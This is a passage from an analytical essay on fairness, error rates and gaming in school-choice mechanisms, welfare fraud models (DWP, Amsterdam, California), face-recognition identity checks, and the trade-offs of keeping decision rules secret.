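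*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) gives an example with three schools, each with one place. A girl's family honestly ranks school A first, B second and C third, and she has the highest priority at B. One boy prefers B, but his family understands the system and expects him to lose there, so they list A first. He has higher priority than the girl at A and gets the place. Another boy's family lists B first, and he gets that place because nobody else listed it first. The girl ends up at C, her last choice.

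Deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted instead, makes every place provisional until the end. When A rejects the girl, she applies to B, which accepts her because of her priority and rejects the boy it had provisionally accepted. He goes to C, his second choice. A child no longer loses her priority at a school by listing it second, so no family can gain by ranking schools dishonestly.

Some parents had become skilled at using Boston's old school choice system. The West Zone Parents Group, with about 180 members, advised them to rank an undersubscribed school first, or to rank a popular school first and a safer, less popular one second. Other parents did not know these tactics. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found that nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of those students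 got none of the schools on their list.

In 2005 the school system's planners argued that a rule that does not reward strategy "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues describe this as a critical argument in the city's decision to change the system that July. The leader of the West Zone group had opposed the change. One explanation, from Pathak and Sönmez, is that under the old system honest families in effect lost priority to strategic ones, who could do at least as well as under the new system if they coordinated.

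Raising a threshold makes manipulation harder but leaves people with a reason to attempt it. Boston's reform removed the reason. Honest families do not always gain from such a reform, although it appeared to be what both resistance to manipulation and fairness to those families required. Pathak and Sönmez note that an honest family could benefit from the old system at the expense of another honest family. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) proves that in large school systems where many children share the same priority, many honest students may prefer the old system, and many strategic ones the new.

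### England's ban on first-preference rules

England banned the Boston system for school places starting in September 2008, partly to protect parents who did not understand it. In *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2026) compared 16 local authorities that had to switch with 49 that already used deferred acceptance. Pathak had helped make the case for the change in Boston, but they found that the ban in England reduced school quality for poorer pupils relative to better-off ones.

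A 2025 draft of the study measures school quality by how much a school contributes to its pupils' success in national exams at the end of compulsory schooling. Before the ban, pupils eligible for free school meals attended schools that scored 10.4 percentage points lower on this measure than other pupils' schools. The switch widened the gap by 0.8 points. It also reduced poorer pupils' access to selective schools, which choose children by entrance test, by 1.1 points relative to other pupils. In the areas with the most selective schools, the fall was 2.5 points.

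Terrier and colleagues attribute this to caution among better-off parents. Under the old rule, naming a selective school first was risky, because parents did not yet know their child's test result and could lose their other choices if the child failed. Some avoided the risk, which left places for poorer children. Once a failed first choice no longer affected the others, more of these parents applied. Poorer children had therefore benefited from other parents' excessive caution. That is a weak reason to keep a confusing rule, but poorer children do lose places when it is removed.

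The evidence is limited because the 16 authorities were more rural than the others, and only three were in the most competitive group, where the effects were largest. All 16 also let parents list only three schools, which gives families some reason to avoid a risky choice even under deferred acceptance. The researchers also found no increase in the achievement gap between richer and poorer pupils three years after they started secondary school.

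The ban had a different effect in areas where only some schools had given priority to first choices. Schools that had to drop this rule enrolled a share of poorer pupils 3.9 percentage points higher than comparable schools did, and fewer of the highest achievers. The rule had put pressure on ambitious families to commit to the schools that used it, and schools near a selective or higher-achieving competitor had been more likely to use it.

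No English school reserved places for poorer children in 2007. New York City and Chicago do reserve places for them at selective high schools, which protects their access even if richer families make no mistakes.

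## Do fraud and identity checks fall harder on honest people in some groups?

A school system can sometimes change its rules so that families no longer gain from acting strategically, but an agency that pays out money cannot remove the temptation to claim under a false name. It has to check people and decide how strict the check should be.

Suppose an agency compares each applicant's selfie with the photo on their identity document, scores the match out of 100, and rejects anyone who scores below a threshold. These invented figures show the results for two groups at two thresholds.

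| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants rejected, group A | 1% | 3% |
| Honest applicants rejected, group B | 3% | 8% |
| Impostors accepted, group A | 4% | 1% |
| Impostors accepted, group B | 10% | 4% |

The stricter threshold stops more impostors and blocks more honest people in both groups, and group B has higher rates of both errors at either threshold. If group B submits 1,000 honest applications and 10 false ones, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 stops fewer than one extra impostor on average and turns away 50 more honest people.

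Separate thresholds would not solve the problem. With a threshold of 60 for group A and 70 for group B, the system accepts 4% of impostors in each group, but it rejects honest people in group B eight times as often. With 70 for A and 60 for B, it rejects 3% of honest people in each group, but it accepts impostors in group B ten times as often. To reduce one error for group B without increasing the other, the agency needs a better way to tell honest people in that group from impostors, such as clearer photographs.

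Fraud checks involve the same trade-off, with the added difficulty that differences in base rates can produce unequal error rates.

### Whom the UK advances model refers

In July 2025 DWP published a fairness assessment of its model for Universal Credit advances, using data from April 2024 to March 2025. It calculated how often the model referred each group's requests to an official, and how often the official then refused payment, which DWP counts as a correct referral. It divided each group's rates by those of a larger comparison group, and called a ratio notable if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

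The last column of the table multiplies DWP's two ratios. It shows how often the model referred a request and an official then refused it, relative to the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate | Share of referrals correct | Requests referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
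| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

People over 65 made up 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner, so the figure of 49.24 is less concerning than its size suggests. The results for people aged 55–65 are more concerning. The model referred them 2.80 times as often as people aged 35–44, and those referrals were correct 0.58 times as often.

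For non-UK nationals, the ratio of 0.97 is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so predictive parity holds. But because the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, it sent them for needless checks about 2.3 times as often. For people aged 55–65, the ratio of needless checks must be higher than 2.8, because a larger share of their referrals was wrong.

DWP uses a different test, which regards the outcome as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, since a group with more referrals should also have more correct ones. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, but the test doesn't measure how far apart the ratios are. If 20% of referrals of single claimants were correct, only about 5% of couples' referrals would be. The model would then have sent couples for needless checks almost exactly as often as single people, although officials refused couples only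 a fifth as often.

### How many of the people it refers are honest?

DWP publishes ratios rather than the share of referrals that end in refusal, but its other figures allow a rough guess. It found the model 2.9 times as effective as a random sample that combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". That phrase must mean that DWP samples the same fraction of each kind, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, the model could be at most twice as effective. The sample therefore resembles requests as a whole.

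DWP estimates that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, the model would be three times better than chance but correct in only about 22% of its referrals, so almost four in five of the people it referred would be honest. The true share of fraudulent requests could be quite different, because the estimate measures money instead of requests, includes honest errors and covers only payments that got past the controls.

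The choice of a random sample as the benchmark also matters. Before DWP used the model, every claimant had to attend an appointment to verify their circumstances before getting an advance. With the model, most claimants avoid a check, so the total burden may have fallen while becoming less evenly shared.

### The department's defence and its critics

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It pointed to the human review and the one-day median delay, and argued that without the model it would have to check everybody or let more fraud through.

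Its most interesting argument is that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a false request may look like a legitimate one from a particular group. A high referral rate for that group therefore does not show that its members commit more fraud. If a gang invents claimants in their early twenties, the data will record fraud by people of that age, and the model will learn to flag real claimants in their early twenties. Honest people then face extra checks because criminals imitated them. Preventing fraud conflicts with fairness here because the details that expose the gang also describe honest claimants.

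The argument fits claimants aged 16–24, whose referrals were correct more often than those of the comparison group. It could also fit non-UK nationals. It is a poor explanation for people aged 55–65, because false claims in that age group should have made referrals more accurate, but the referrals were much less accurate. DWP accepts that for these older groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it. DWP also gave nationality as a reason for retraining. In its conclusion, it describes referrals of non-UK nationals as correct less often, but its own statistics show no significant difference.

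The assessment covers only one characteristic protected by equality law, age. Universal Credit asks claimants optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but fewer than 70% of those the model classed as high-risk gave a usable answer, and DWP does not analyse data below that level. The rule is statistically sound. If the model refers 1,000 people and 600 answer, 150 of whom are Black, the true number of Black people could be anywhere from 150 to 550, depending on who did not answer. But the rule leaves DWP unable to say whether the model treats women, disabled people or ethnic minorities fairly, or whether it is hardest on a combined group such as older women. Data on nationality, couple status and reported illness cannot substitute for data on the protected characteristics.

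Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and may be using this limitation to excuse itself from its legal duty (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP could reduce the problem by asking a random sample of claimants, after their cases close, for the details needed to run such tests, and by following up with those who do not reply.

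Campaigners had been pressing for years. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom-of-information law to obtain an earlier internal analysis, which found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". Statistical significance is weak support for that claim, because with around a million requests a year even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The size of the ratios for non-UK nationals and older people is better evidence. The committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, according to the Public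 Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

The other criticism is that the model achieves little. The department's most senior official wrote to the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield, 2025). Officials had refused about 7,000 requests it flagged. Trendall calculated that this was about 2,300 refusals a year, less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid, but could not obtain the cost of building and running the model.

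DWP says the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half, after it had reached about 100,000 suspected cases in 18 months before 2020. But Schofield attributes most of the fall to the department's controls as a whole. He also acknowledges that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many requests are fraudulent. The model may deter people from attempting fraud, but nobody has measured that effect.

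If 22% of referrals were correct, the 7,000 refusals would have come with about 25,000 needless checks. Delaying 25,000 people by a day to save a few million pounds might be defensible, but less so if the delay is not the only burden. The National Audit Office reports in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find and provide more evidence. If an official refuses an honest person who cannot find the evidence, DWP counts the referral as correct.

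### What has happened since the assessment

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in Britain, closed its inquiry into possible discrimination by nationality in August 2026. After seeing classified material, it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It also concluded that the Europeans it protects are at no greater risk of disadvantage.

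The first finding does not establish the second, because other details, such as a short work history in Britain, can stand in for nationality. The ratio of 2.27 measures the result, whatever the inputs were. That ratio covers all non-UK nationals together. Europeans might have a lower one, but DWP's assessment does not report a separate figure for them.

DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, and the committee published it in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October an opposition MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The minister replied in *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026) that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for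 fraud investigation", and gave no rates. Her answer depends on a narrow meaning of "investigation", since the advances model refers requests to officials who look for fraud.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP is testing a second use, in which a model helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review and staff make every decision. Researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. These targeted case reviews involve around 6,000 staff, a much larger operation than the advances check. They also affect people who already depend on the benefit, so a mistake could disrupt a household's regular income instead of delaying one advance. If DWP keeps reviewing some claims at random during the test, it can compare the new model's errors across groups from the start.

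### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to make its welfare fraud model fair before using it on real applicants. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find more wrong applications among those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It gave its code and summary results to investigative journalists, who describe the project in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

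The model, called Smart Check, scored each application using 15 details, none of which was gender, ethnicity or another characteristic protected by discrimination law. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each detail affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

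The city learned from past investigations and compared results between groups. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

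Flags against non-Dutch applicants were more accurate, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. The percentages imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others in these data warranted investigation. The COMPAS scores had the same pattern, for the same reason.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that the share of flags that were wrong measured efficiency more than harm. But the measure it chose also has a weakness when base rates are far apart. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, a blameless applicant's risk of being flagged would still have been 26% in the Dutch group and 34% in the other. The difference would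 be small in ordinary use, where far fewer applications warrant investigation. With base rates of 5% and 10%, for example, the risk would be only about 6% higher in one group than in the other.

By Amsterdam's measure, DWP's advances model does badly, because it needlessly refers non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often as UK nationals.

The city then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had shown a different bias, wrongly investigating women more often than men and, it appears, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

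The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose the files contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 warranted investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. A common form of reweighting counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups appear to have 50 such cases. Among the applicants who did not warrant investigation, it counts each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25. The model then can't gain accuracy by treating nationality, or a detail that stands in for it, as a sign of a wrong application.

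The city reweighted only for nationality, which almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. However, reweighting widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

### Why the pilot failed

In a 2023 pilot, Amsterdam used the reweighted model to screen all new applications (June–August according to Lighthouse Reports, April–July according to the city's algorithm register). This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted them. The city shelved it in late November 2023 because the system was, in the Pulitzer Center's words, "still not fair and effective".

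The excess investigations probably came from the model's training data. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will overestimate everyone's risk. If the training rate was 50% and the real rate 7%, the correction is to multiply the odds by 0.07/0.93. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1, which become 0.096 to 1, so the city was in effect treating a risk of about 9% as 56%. To flag only people with a true risk of at least 56%, it would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

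The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. New applicants may have differed from those in the old files, so weights chosen for one population overcorrected in the other. Officials also disagreed about what warranted investigation, which makes every error rate uncertain. Chance could also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 women and 82 men from groups of equal size, the gap would be 22%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

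Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made it harder to tell whether the model was less fair than they were. The city could not compare the two on the same applications, but it could have found out by sending a random half of applications through the old process.

Amsterdam abandoned a model over gaps much smaller than those DWP accepts. The two decisions may still be consistent, because an investigation in Amsterdam could be far more intrusive and DWP's model outperformed its benchmark. But that benchmark was random selection, which is much easier to outperform than the experienced staff Amsterdam compared its model with.

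### California stopped the payments first

Criminals filed large numbers of false unemployment claims in California during the pandemic. Around the end of 2020, the state's Employment Development Department suspended payments on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as suspicious, before anybody had checked the flags. The department later confirmed that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature.

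About 45% of the flags were therefore correct, roughly twice the share that would be correct among DWP's referrals on the guess above. Yet the flags did far more damage, because people who had lost their jobs went without income until they could prove their identity. California could have used the same software to decide whose documents to examine first and kept paying long-standing claims in the meantime, though it would have lost more money to fraud.

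The totals do not show which groups the 600,000 people belonged to. Proving identity can be harder for people who have recently moved, changed their names, or don't have a smartphone. California sent many claimants to ID.me, the service that people had tried to fool with masks and deepfakes, so whether an honest person got her money back could depend on how well a computer recognised her face.

### Recognising a face

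A face-based identity check compares two pictures and scores their similarity. It can accept an impostor as the person in the document (a false match) or reject the real holder (a false non-match). Both errors are easy to measure in a test, unlike errors in fraud detection, because the researchers know who is in each photograph.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is still the largest study of demographic differences in face recognition. It tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. They were usually highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for people from Eastern Europe, and higher for women than for men. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces,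 which suggests that the photographs used in training are part of the cause. False non-match rates differed much less, usually by a factor of less than 3. NIST has continued to test newer algorithms, many of which are more accurate, so the 2019 figures do not describe any particular product on sale today.

A high false match rate is both a security weakness and a form of unfairness. Suppose a threshold lets through 1 in 10,000 impostors in one group and 1 in 100 in another. A gang that tries 500 stolen identities, using accomplices of a similar age and appearance to the victims, should expect five successes in the second group and almost certainly none in the first. Victims in the second group may find that somebody has claimed benefits in their names. They will not have failed any check, so an agency that only counts complaints from rejected applicants will overlook them.

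The US General Services Administration, which runs the federal government's shared sign-in service, studied how often identity checks wrongly reject honest people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for five commercial products, tested on 3,991 volunteers who photographed their identity documents and took selfies. Two products performed equally well for every group, within the margin of error. One rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often, and another favoured Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

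One of the two products found to work equally well across groups wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, give or take 4.5 percentage points, so a real difference of a few points between groups could have gone undetected. Even if there was no difference, an agency that used the product for 100,000 honest claimants would turn away about 10,500 of them at the first attempt.

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm that police use to search their database of custody photographs. Such a search compares one face with millions, so it has many more chances of producing a false match than an identity check does. In the laboratory's 2025 results, searches at a low threshold for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The single figure for Black people is misleading, because the rate was 0.4%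 for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

Police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce these disparities, then lowered it again after forces complained. According to police documents that the *Guardian* described in December 2025, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been wrong, but others would have been useful leads. A benefits agency is instead under pressure to raise its threshold, because a higher one keeps out more impostors, but it also locks out more genuine claimants.

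### Telling a face from a mask

Face matching alone cannot stop a thief who holds up the victim's photograph, because the photograph matches. Identity services therefore add a test for signs that the camera is pointed at paper, a screen or a mask instead of a live person. This test, too, can fail by accepting a fake or rejecting a real face.

NIST tested 82 such detectors against nine kinds of attack in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). Some developers' software could catch two or three kinds, but none caught them all. An agency that tests its detector only with printed photographs therefore learns little about whether it would catch silicone masks. An attacker can also feed synthetic video directly into the app in place of the camera's signal. This leaves no paper edge or screen glare to find, so the defence has to establish that the video came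 from a real camera.

Every additional test also gives honest people another chance to fail. If the face matcher wrongly rejects 3% of a group and the spoof detector independently rejects 4% of the rest, 6.9% of the group cannot get through. With rates of 6% and 8%, 13.5% cannot. There is much less public evidence on how spoof detectors perform across groups than on how face matchers do. Spoof detectors are worth studying because one that analyses how skin reflects light might perform differently on dark skin or in a badly lit room.

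People who fail an automated identity check need another way to prove who they are, such as an appointment at an office. Impostors can use that option too, and will prefer it if it is easier to cheat. If an agency tries to discourage them by making it slow or distant, the honest people whom the software recognises least well also have to wait longer or travel further.

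## Does secrecy protect a decision rule, and what does it cost?

An agency can also try to make its checks harder to evade by hiding how they work. In the case that led to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), DWP argued that publishing details of its fraud systems would help criminals commit fraud by showing them how its computers work and where it gathers information.

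Opponents of secrecy reply that people cannot contest a rule they don't know. If an out-of-date address makes a claimant look suspicious, she has no reason to correct it unless she knows that the rule uses addresses. Björkegren and colleagues note that European data protection law requires agencies to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

The harm secrecy does depends on what the rule determines. If the rule determines who is entitled to a benefit, hiding it prevents people from telling whether they qualify. If it determines only which claims an official checks, the case for secrecy is stronger, because claimants can still read the eligibility rules and appeal against a refusal.

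### Who can learn a secret rule

Secrecy offers less protection against people who have inside knowledge or the patience to experiment. The invented fraud model from earlier scores claims as 0.6a + 0.3b and sends those at 0.5 or more to a caseworker. Suppose a gang that doesn't know the formula files test claims with b fixed at 0.4. It starts with a at 0.5, raises a if the claim passes, lowers it if a caseworker checks the claim, and halves the step each time. After seven claims, the gang knows the cut-off, a = 0.63, to within 0.01. With another seven at b = 0.8, it finds a cut-off of 0.43. The gang now knows that a counts twice as much as b and can design false claims that pass, while an honest claimant, who files only one claim, learns almost nothing about the rule.

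The gang must also be able to tell when a check has happened. An extra day's wait is a clue, but DWP reports that its other fraud controls cause a similar delay, and some of its checks are random. A gang would therefore have to repeat its tests, which some fraudsters are willing to do. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a con artist who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in one day.

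Security engineers have long distrusted secret designs. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. This principle only partly applies to a fraud model. Users can replace a cipher's key without weakening the cipher, because one random key is as good as another. A fraud model's weights describe what fraud looks like, so an agency cannot replace them with random ones without losing accuracy. A random draw is the closest thing to a key. The agency can reveal that it checks one claim in 50 at random, as long as nobody knows which one.

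### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia provides the best real-world evidence for the official argument. In the 1990s its municipalities began interviewing households in poorer neighbourhoods. A computer program turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) uses the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the records show a sharp drop in the number of people with scores just above 47 compared with just below it, and the drop became steeper over time. National household surveys, in which nobody could gain from a low score,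 show no such drop.

The records also contain signs of how people cheated. On a single day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods who all had a score of 31 and identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with half of the people in a representative survey. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had usually falsified the answers rather than the scores. Some families also reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview.

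The loss was large, but Colombia is weaker evidence against publication than it first appears, because the government gave the formula to officials who also controlled the data. Local politicians could win votes by making people eligible, and the break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. It tended to be smaller where newspapers sold more copies and more community organisations monitored officials. Politicians had also benefited from public ignorance. In the early years many people believed an interview alone would qualify them, and municipalities held more interviews around elections. Colombia mainly shows the risk from insiders who know a rule and can change the records. Keeping the formula from the public would not have stopped them.

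### What disclosure cost in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured what happens when people learn a decision rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. The app also paid them every week.

At first the payments did not depend on how people used their phones, so the researchers could observe normal habits. They then paid people to change one habit at a time, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each habit was to change. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classed as a high earner, as intelligent or as some other type.

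Some participants knew only which type the app was looking for. Others also saw the formula and could use sliders to calculate their earnings. An updated appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example of a formula that paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

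Secrecy did confuse people. When they couldn't see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. The table shows the typical error, or the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. The researchers designed the "manipulation-aware" rule to account for gaming.

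| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The disclosed manipulation-aware rule had an error only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's (about 8% in the 2020 version of the study). That comparison slightly understates the effect of disclosure, because the secret manipulation-aware rule was the most accurate of all, and disclosing it raised its error by 11%. The estimates are imprecise, and the 9.3% could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 18%.

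These figures are averages over several targets, some much easier to predict than others. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so there was little accuracy to lose. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant.

A benefits agency should not expect the same percentages. The participants had less than a week to respond to each rule, and the rules used at most three features. A fraudster may have months to prepare and much more to gain, but also risks prosecution.

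### How a rule can allow for manipulation

The manipulation-aware method assumes that changing a habit by an amount d costs a person ½cd², where c is larger for habits that are harder to change. If the rule pays her β for each unit of change, she gains βd, so her best choice is d = β/c. The Kenyan estimates of c were 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts or make two more calls.

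An ordinary method chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour, x. The manipulation-aware method fits the behaviour it expects once people know the rule:

min over α and β of E[ (y − α − β(x + β/c))² ].

Here y is the correct payment and α is a fixed amount that everyone receives. If everyone changed their behaviour equally, gaming would not reduce accuracy, because the method could lower α to compensate. Gaming reduces accuracy because some people change their behaviour more than others. In Kenya, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her habits as a person at the 10th.

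Suppose a rule pays one cent per text, and half the participants respond by sending 10 extra texts and the other half by sending 30, which raises their payments by 10 or 30 cents. Lowering α by the average of 20 cents leaves everyone's payment wrong by 10 cents. If the rule pays half a cent instead, people send 5 or 15 extra texts, worth 2.5 or 7.5 cents, and the remaining error is 2.5 cents. Halving the weight therefore cuts the error from gaming by three-quarters, but it also loses some of the information in the texts. The method therefore reduces a weight most when the feature is easy to change and adds little to the prediction.

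When predicting income, the manipulation-aware rule put 13% less weight on outgoing calls and 73% less on outgoing texts than the standard rule did. It also used evening texts, which are harder to change. Banning every feature that people can manipulate is cruder and may leave too little information for a useful prediction.

Many organisations instead keep a rule secret and retrain it when people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining in a deliberately difficult case. Each new rule looked accurate on its training data but failed once people responded to it. The weight on the most easily manipulated feature kept swinging between high and low. The first rule's squared error was 0.25 in training and 4,198 in use, while the manipulation-aware rule's was about 7 in both.

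A benefits agency could hardly pay people to hide their income just to measure how easily they do it, but it might use a survey instead. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The difficulty of manipulation implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations, rules based on the guesses did substantially better than the standard rule for one of two targets and about as well for the other.

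### What Britain withholds

DWP's December 2025 transparency record for the advances model describes the model's purpose, how officials use it and when the department retrains it. DWP withholds many other details under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose release would harm the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld details include the model's name, version and architecture, how often DWP uses it, and how the department collected and cleaned the training data.

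A list of the model's inputs might help someone cheat, but the version number seems less likely to. Big Brother Watch has obtained internal documents showing that the model scores almost a million requests a year, so the scale of its use is not much of a secret either. DWP also withholds information about whether its data are complete and representative. That information could help outsiders understand why referrals of older claimants are so often wrong, and it probably wouldn't help a fraudster much.

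In 2024 DWP declined to publish its fairness analysis, saying this could "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", the Public Law Project reported. But a year later it published a fairness assessment with referral ratios by age and nationality. A minister gave a similar reason for refusing to publish the results of machine learning trials on advances, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*.

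The tribunal case shows how hard secrecy is to challenge. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, who leads research at Big Brother Watch, asked DWP for its assessments of the data protection risks of its machine-learning systems. DWP refused, then released heavily redacted versions in February 2023. Hurfurt accepted that some details, such as those on cyber security, should stay secret. He disputed how much DWP had removed, but could not argue in detail about passages he had not seen.

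A former head of analytics at DWP gave the First-tier Tribunal two examples of organised benefit fraud. In one, a gang falsely claimed £53.9 million using fake documents, and when the department rejected a claim, the gang tried again until it succeeded. The tribunal noted that there was no suggestion in either case that the criminals had used knowledge of how DWP processes data. This suggests that limiting repeated claims and checking documents would have done more to stop these gangs than hiding the model. It does not prove that such knowledge would be useless to them, since the details were secret at the time.

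The tribunal gave no significant weight to DWP's own opinion about the danger, and criticised the assessments as poorly written. It thought much of the information in them did not belong there, and that removing it would have left a meaningless document. The poor drafting therefore made disclosure harder. The tribunal dismissed the appeal in March 2026, almost four years after the request.

An agency can also refuse a request for information because answering it would cost too much. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 case about the algorithm that sets the order in which the Department for Work and Pensions tells people on older benefits to move to Universal Credit. The tribunal found that the department held more information than it had acknowledged, but that providing it would exceed the legal cost limit.

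DWP's precautions against automation bias prevent caseworkers from seeing why the advances model selected someone for a check, so even a sympathetic caseworker can't explain the selection.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court took a stricter view of secrecy in 2020. The case concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined government data on work, benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government refused to publish the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. It also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

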